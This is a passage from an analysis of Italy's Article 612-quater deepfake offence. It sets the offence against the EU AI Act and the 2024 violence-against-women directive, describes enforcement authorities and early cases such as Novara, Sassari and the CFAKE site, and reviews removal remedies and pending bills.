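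Under the EU ban's recitals, realism depends on how credibly the material depicts the person's face, voice or body, even if the surrounding scene is unreal. A realistic fake nude would therefore still be banned if it had "AI" written across it or an absurd background. Under Article 612-quater, by contrast, a court might decide that either feature meant the picture could not deceive anyone. The EU ban also applies earlier, when someone supplies or uses the tool, before any image has circulated.

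A gap remains for pictures kept private. If the teenager in the earlier example makes the picture and keeps it to himself, the EU ban probably does not apply to him because his use is personal, and Article 612-quater does not apply because he has not spread anything. The app's provider may still be liable.

Someone who runs a commercial fake-nude service and posts the results could face both an administrative fine and a criminal trial. The regulation expressly allows prosecution, but where a fine is severe enough to count as criminal, states must respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule against trying or punishing a person twice for the same conduct. Prosecutors could argue that making an image and spreading it are different acts. That argument is stronger when days or weeks separate the two than when one automated service generates and publishes the image in a single step.

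### The directive and Italy's demand for actual harm

The AI Act applies directly in Italy, but Directive 2024/1385 sets minimum rules on violence against women and domestic violence that each state must write into its own law by 14 June 2027. Article 5(1)(b) of the directive requires states to criminalise intentionally producing, manipulating or altering images, videos or similar material so that a person appears to take part in sexually explicit activities, and then making the material accessible to the public through information and communication technologies. This applies when the person has not consented and the conduct is likely to cause them serious harm. Recital 19 expressly includes deepfakes.

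| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) | Directive, Article 5(1)(b) | Article 612-quater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Supplying an AI system or using it to make the material | Making the material and then making it accessible to the public | Spreading the material, probably even to one person |
| Content | Realistic intimate parts or sexual activity | Apparent participation in sexually explicit activities | Any deceptive image, video or voice |
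| Technique | AI | Any | AI |
| Harm | No separate harm element | Likely serious harm | Actual unjust harm |
| Sanction | Administrative fine | Criminal penalty set by each state | One to five years in prison |

The argument that Italy falls short of the directive starts with harm. The directive requires states to punish publication that is *likely* to cause serious harm, but an Italian prosecutor has to prove that harm occurred. Suppose a man uploads a fake sex video of his former wife to a public site, and the site deletes it before anyone she knows has seen it. Publication was likely to cause her serious harm, but the defence could argue that it caused none. Fragasso regards the requirement to prove harm as an addition that the directive does not call for. Picotti warns that the EU could find the offence insufficient, which would force parliament to correct it.

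The best reply uses Picotti's own broad reading of harm. If shame or loss of control over one's image is enough, publishing a believable sex video will almost always harm the person in it, and the two tests will usually give the same result. The Italian threshold is also lower in one way, since the harm need not be serious. If no harm follows, the court can consider an attempt. But Italian courts generally require direct intent for an attempt, so a man who merely accepted the risk of hurting his former wife might avoid conviction.

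Judges cannot fully remove the difference between the article and the directive through interpretation. Once the deadline for implementing the directive has passed, they must read Italian law in line with it as far as possible, but they may not use a directive to create or increase a defendant's criminal liability. Presuming harm in every case, against the wording of the article, would come close to doing that. The broad reading works well in most trials, but clearer wording in the article would be better.

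Unlike Article 612-quater, the directive does not require the use of AI, and no reading of "harm" can close this gap. Someone who forges a pornographic scene by hand and publishes it commits an act that the directive requires states to punish, but Article 612-quater does not apply, so an adult victim must rely on defamation and the other older laws.

Italy still has six months before the deadline. Parliament could add a separate offence for fabricated sexual material, which would require likely serious harm but not the use of AI, and leave Article 612-quater to cover other fakes, such as voices and political fakes. This would be close to the narrower offence that Fragasso preferred from the start. Parliament might use Senate bill 1678 for this, but only if the bill's final wording met the directive's test. Changing the harm element of Article 612-quater itself would be riskier, because it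 would also affect non-sexual fakes.

### Who enforces the AI Act in Italy

Law 132/2025 named two national AI authorities, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 gave Italy the detailed system of supervision, inspections and penalties that the AI Act needs. It took effect on 23 October, almost twelve weeks after Article 50 of the Act began to apply. The government prepared the decree separately from Legislative Decree 160/2026, which dealt with criminal and civil liability. In its opinion on the draft of 29 July, Garante Privacy (2026), Italy's data protection authority, said the text had fifty-one articles and that the two decrees were based on different parts of the powers parliament had granted.

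Cristina Mingo's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, published by Studio Cataldi, describes how Italian authorities divide their roles under the AI Act. ACN is the general market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point for the EU. AgID supervises the bodies that assess whether AI systems conform to the rules. The Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS monitor high-risk systems in their own sectors. The data protection authority handles sensitive areas such as biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. An advertising agency in Milan that publishes an undisclosed deep fake would normally answer to ACN.

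The European Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, will supervise many of the best-known image generators. The European Union's 2026 amendments give it exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. Customers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision, so a single advertisement could involve both the AI Office, which supervises the generator, and ACN, which supervises the agency that used it. If ACN suspects that a provider under the AI Office's supervision has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

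These rules leave criminal cases with the police and prosecutors. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can complain to the competent authority about the app, but she must still file a *querela* with the police or prosecutors against the person who spread the picture. The three-month limit for filing keeps running while the authority considers her complaint.

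## The first investigations and what they show

By early December 2026, almost fourteen months after Article 612-quater took effect, police had reported several people to prosecutors over fake nudes, and politicians had called for the offence to be used against an opponent. The press accounts of these cases mention no indictment, plea bargain or conviction under the article, no ruling on it by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, and no official count of proceedings.

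Italian journalists often write that a suspect is *denunciato*, meaning that someone, usually the police, has reported the person to prosecutors. The word is easy to mistranslate as "charged". *Indagato* means that prosecutors are investigating the person. A suspect becomes a defendant only if prosecutors seek a trial, and they may instead ask a judge to close the case. Prosecutors normally have a year to investigate after registering a suspect's name and can extend that period, so it is not surprising that cases from the summer of 2026 have yet to reach a courtroom.

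| Case | Alleged conduct | Offence cited | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novara, June 2026 | Sharing fake nudes of many women in messaging channels | A description that matches Article 612-quater | Police searched the suspect's home and reported him |
| Near Parma, June 2026 | Posting a fake nude on social media | Defamation and spreading falsified AI images | Carabinieri reported a man |
| CFAKE website, June 2026 | Publishing fake pornography of famous women | A US offence and unspecified French charges | Site blocked, domains seized, one arrest in France |
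| Meloni and Trump selfie, June 2026 | Posting an AI image of the two leaders | Article 612-quater, cited by politicians | Public calls for prosecution |
| Siracusano image, September 2026 | Sharing a manipulated image of an MP | Article 612-quater, in press discussion | Public dispute |
| Rimini, October 2026 | Making and sharing fake nudes of an underage girl | None named | Police reported one minor |
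| Sassari, videos from 2020 | Posting fake sexual videos of Giorgia Meloni | Defamation | Trial, with judgment due in January 2027 |

### Fake nudes in Novara, Parma and Rimini

The Novara case is the clearest use of the new offence so far. In December 2025 a young woman went to the police after finding manipulated versions of her photographs in chats that the suspect ran. According to Sky TG24's *'Spogliava' ragazze con l'IA e le metteva online, denunciato a Novara* (2026), investigators believe he took ordinary pictures of women from social media, used "deepnude" software to make the women appear naked, and shared the results with hundreds of subscribers. On the prosecutors' instructions, police searched him, his home and his devices, and they began identifying many other victims. Sky TG24 does not give an article number, but it describes the offence as spreading, without consent, AI-altered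 images that could mislead people about whether they are genuine, which closely follows the wording of Article 612-quater.

Other coverage of the same case is less reliable on this point. Zazoom's *Novara indagato per foto fake* (2026), a summary reposted from another site, gives the penalty as one to six years in prison and a fine of up to €15,000. Those are the penalties for Article 612-ter. A penalty quoted in a news story is therefore poor evidence of which offence prosecutors have in mind.

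Several more women in Novara filed complaints after the case became public. Fakes of different women are most naturally treated as separate offences, so prosecutors will normally need a complaint from each woman, and the suspect could be tried over some victims but not others. The three-month deadline for filing also varied, depending on when each woman found out. A woman who first heard about the chats from the police in June had until September, but one who had recognised herself in January and had not filed a complaint was already too late.

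In a case near Parma involving a single picture, the Carabinieri, Italy's military police force, reported a 31-year-old man who had allegedly used AI to undress a young woman in the picture and posted it on social media. Zazoom's *Spoglia una ragazza con l'intelligenza artificiale e posta la foto sui social* (2026), which summarises a ParmaToday report, lists the suspected offences as defamation and spreading falsified AI images. Citing both makes sense because, if prosecutors cannot prove that the man used AI or that the image could deceive anyone, they can still pursue defamation over a post that several people saw.

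In Rimini, police reported a minor on suspicion of making and sharing pictures that put an underage girl's face on a naked body. imgpress' *Rimini, minorenne denunciato per la diffusione di immagini manipolate artificialmente* (2026) describes how detectives examined devices and reconstructed the order in which people had shared the files to trace them to their source. Newsrimini's *Foto hard di una ragazza create da intelligenza artificiale. Indagine su minori* (2026) had reported a day earlier that the case involved several minors.

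imgpress names no article of the Penal Code, and the girl's age makes this more than a detail. The older offence on virtual child abuse images, Article 600-quater.1, may fit the case better than Article 612-quater. It covers making the images as well as sharing them, has no separate harm requirement and does not depend on a complaint. The suspect's age matters too. Italian law does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, and a juvenile court can suspend the trial of an older teenager for a period of probation and then close the case. Rimini may therefore never produce a judgment on the new offence.

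In all three cases, the police had found a suspect, which is usually when they tell the press about an investigation. Unsuccessful complaints and prosecutors' decisions to drop cases rarely make the news. The reports are good evidence that local police can trace some offenders, but they cannot show how often the police fail, how many victims never complain, or how many cases fail because the harm requirement isn't met.

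### The Sassari trial over fake videos of Meloni

The most advanced deepfake case involving a well-known victim does not use Article 612-quater. *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* (Caputo, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Sassari, Sardinia, accuse a 43-year-old man of putting Meloni's face on actresses in pornographic films. He allegedly posted the videos on a US-based adult site in 2020, when she was a member of parliament but not yet prime minister. On 4 December 2026 the prosecutor asked for two months in prison for defamation.

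The new offence cannot apply, because the Italian constitution forbids punishing anyone under a criminal law that took effect after the act. Article 612-quater carries a minimum sentence of one year, six times what the prosecutor requested, although a court could reduce it for mitigating circumstances.

The prosecutor argued that the videos damaged Meloni's dignity and credibility and were meant to discredit her politically. In a case under Article 612-quater, a prosecutor could argue that the same effects were unjust harm. Meloni has joined the trial as a civil party, which lets a victim claim compensation within the criminal case. She is asking for €150,000 and intends to give any award to initiatives that combat violence against women.

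The postal police, the state police branch that deals with online crime, found a suspect even though the site was foreign. They traced the uploads through an IP address and a username, then searched a home and seized mobile phones. But even this relatively successful case will have taken more than six years from upload to judgment, and Meloni had a lawyer and a public profile that most victims lack.

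### The CFAKE website

CFAKE, a site that published fake pornography of famous women, was harder to investigate because its owner used a privacy service to hide the registration details and its users uploaded material under more than a thousand screen names. The Italian postal police opened an inquiry in October 2025 after receiving several reports about CFAKE, and blocked the site in June 2026, according to Il Messaggero's *Deepfake sessuali e intelligenza artificiale*.

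To block a site, internet providers in Italy normally stop customers from reaching its address. The site stays online elsewhere, and people in Italy can often get round the block with a virtual private network. Shutting CFAKE down required help from abroad. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, credits the Italian postal police with bringing the site to American attention. US investigators gathered evidence and passed it to France, where police arrested someone in Nice on 10 June on French charges and seized cryptocurrency.

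American court documents show that a judge in New Jersey, where a server had hosted the site around January, issued the seizure warrant on 5 June. The warrant ordered Verisign, which manages all .com addresses, to redirect CFAKE's two domains to servers chosen by the authorities. This cut off both addresses worldwide. An owner can still move the files to a new address, though, and what appeared to be an identical copy of CFAKE had already opened under a second domain in 2025.

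The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* attributes the operation's success to the Cybercrime Convention, which lets countries ask each other to preserve data quickly, obtain it from companies and seize it. Italian prosecutors applying Article 612-quater will need the same help whenever the evidence is on a foreign server, such as one in New Jersey, because the new offence does not itself give them access to it.

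None of the American or Council of Europe accounts mentions Article 612-quater, and it would have been awkward to apply. In an affidavit attached to the United States District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026), a Homeland Security agent quotes CFAKE's opening page, which described the pictures as "digitally retouched and altered". An Italian defence lawyer could argue that pictures labelled this way cannot deceive anyone. The owner registered the main domain in 2007, long before modern image generators existed, so people may have forged some of the older pictures by hand. Others may have appeared before October 2025 and not since.

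The agent did not regard the notice on the site as an obstacle. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual forgeries of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm, whereas Article 612-quater always requires actual harm. The US law expressly includes psychological, financial and reputational harm, and it excludes matters of public concern. Its wording is more specific than the Italian "unjust harm", so it avoids some of the vagueness Fragasso complains about.

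### Politicians and the offence

In June 2026 Marco Pellegrini, a deputy from the opposition Five Star Movement, posted an AI-generated selfie of Meloni and Donald Trump with a caption calling it the photo she had begged for. Adnkronos' *Meloni-Trump, deputato M5S pubblica 'selfie'* (2026) quotes two leading members of Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, saying that Article 612-quater might apply. The party's Senate leader, Lucio Malan, argued that prosecutors could act without a complaint because the target was a public authority. Galeazzo Bignami, its leader in the Chamber of Deputies, said he expected them to act promptly. il Giornale's *Foto fake di Meloni con Trump, rischio indagine per il pentastellato Pellegrini* (2026) reported that Pellegrini risked an investigation, but not that one had begun.

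The image could probably deceive people. It carried the logo of an Instagram account whose owner had said there that the image was obviously AI-generated, but many users on Pellegrini's Facebook page did not question whether it was real. The disclosure on Instagram was little use to people who saw only the Facebook repost.

Unjust harm would be harder to prove. A selfie with the American president is not humiliating in itself, and most of the insult came from the accompanying words, in which Pellegrini called Meloni inadequate, ridiculous and servile. The prosecution's best argument is that readers could take the picture as evidence for the caption, and believe that she really had begged for a photograph. Pellegrini might also invoke the constitutional immunity for opinions that members of parliament express in the exercise of their duties, though it covers a Facebook post only if the post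 is connected with parliamentary work.

Ten days earlier, Meloni had responded differently to a fake picture of herself in lingerie: she reposted it. Adnkronos' *Meloni mezza nuda sul letto?* (2026) reports that she also told a meeting of the business association Confcommercio that such images should be labelled as AI-generated. If every creator did this, Article 612-quater would apply less often, but the images might be just as degrading.

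The image of Matilde Siracusano, an MP from Forza Italia, is a harder case. Huffington Post's *Da Boldrini a Siracusano. Deepfake e fotomontaggi Ai* reported in September that Roberto Vannacci, a general turned politician, had reshared the image, apparently the satirical montage with the "Calabria" cake. Resharing can be enough for this offence, but each person who shares an image must have the necessary intent. Someone who believes a picture is genuine does not intend to spread a fake, and someone who shares an absurd scene can say he thought nobody would believe it.

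The scene also makes it unclear whether prosecutors need a complaint. The cake points to the politicians' public role, but undressing Siracusano has nothing to do with her office, and it is uncertain whether a single MP counts as a "public authority". Filing a complaint would have been safer. If she first learned of the image in late September, the three-month deadline for filing one expires in late December 2026.

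### Getting an image blocked or removed

Even a quick prosecution may leave the picture online, so victims often need a faster remedy first. They can ask the data protection authority to intervene, and it must act within 48 hours of a report that sexually explicit material is at risk of being spread. This is most useful before publication, such as when a former partner is threatening to post a video. However, parliament designed the procedure for images meant to stay private, so fabricated nudes raise the same difficulty as under Article 612-ter. Victims of a cloned voice or a fake political speech can complain to the authority under ordinary privacy law, but the 48-hour deadline does not apply.

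A victim can also report the image to the platform. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, platforms must give priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers", and national authorities can issue removal orders. The communications regulator AGCOM coordinates enforcement in Italy, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. For intimate images, victims can also use StopNCII.org, which turns a picture into a digital fingerprint that participating platforms, including Meta's, use to recognise copies. This doesn't require a police investigation, but it works only on participating sites and may miss edited copies.

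The removal tools that the government was asked to create under Law 132/2025 could help the victims whom the 48-hour rule leaves out, if the tools covered voices and non-sexual fakes.

### Proposals on faster removal and platform duties

Five Star deputies proposed much stricter removal rules the day before the date of Law 132/2025. Their bill, *Introduzione dell'articolo 144-ter del codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali* (Morfino, Appendino and colleagues, 2025), would give hosting companies thirty minutes to remove or disable a non-consensual sexual image after a notice from a trusted flagger or a new contact point at AGCOM. The companies would also have to stop anyone from posting it again. A national register would hold fingerprints of reported images, and internet providers would use filters to block access to the images.

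The bill's deadlines are odd, because a company would have 48 hours to comply with a removal order from prosecutors or the postal police but only thirty minutes to act on a notice from an approved charity. Thirty minutes would also leave a small hosting company almost no time to check for mistakes. The bill covers only sexual content, so it threatens satire less than a rule for all deepfakes would. It could also be hard to enforce, since the Digital Services Act already harmonises platforms' duties across the EU and Italy might struggle to impose a stricter deadline on a company based in Ireland.

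Other parts of the bill respond more directly to the problems in these cases. Companies would have to keep relevant logs for ninety days after removing an image, to preserve evidence of who posted it. Victims would get free legal representation whatever their income. Morfino and colleagues also drafted their own Article 612-quater, which covers only sexual content and does not require proof of harm or deception. This is close to the narrow offence that Fragasso preferred, and it would remove the difficulty that CFAKE's notice creates. A separate offence, punishable by two to six years in prison, would cover people who run or finance online spaces dedicated to such material.

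Noi Moderati, a small party in the governing coalition, has proposed a bill to limit online anonymity. 9colonne, an Italian news agency, reports that the bill would require platforms to verify users through the state's digital identity system or electronic identity card, keep logs for twelve months and appoint someone to monitor content. It would also require rapid removal systems and marks on deepfakes. Platforms that do not comply would face fines of up to €1 million and closure.

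Identity checks could save investigators weeks of work when a suspect uses a cooperative platform, but they would also affect millions of innocent people, including whistleblowers and abuse victims with good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks would have done little about CFAKE, whose owner was hiding their own identity and had no reason to check anyone else's. Italy could threaten to close such a site, but if the server and owner were abroad, Italy alone could only block access from within the country.
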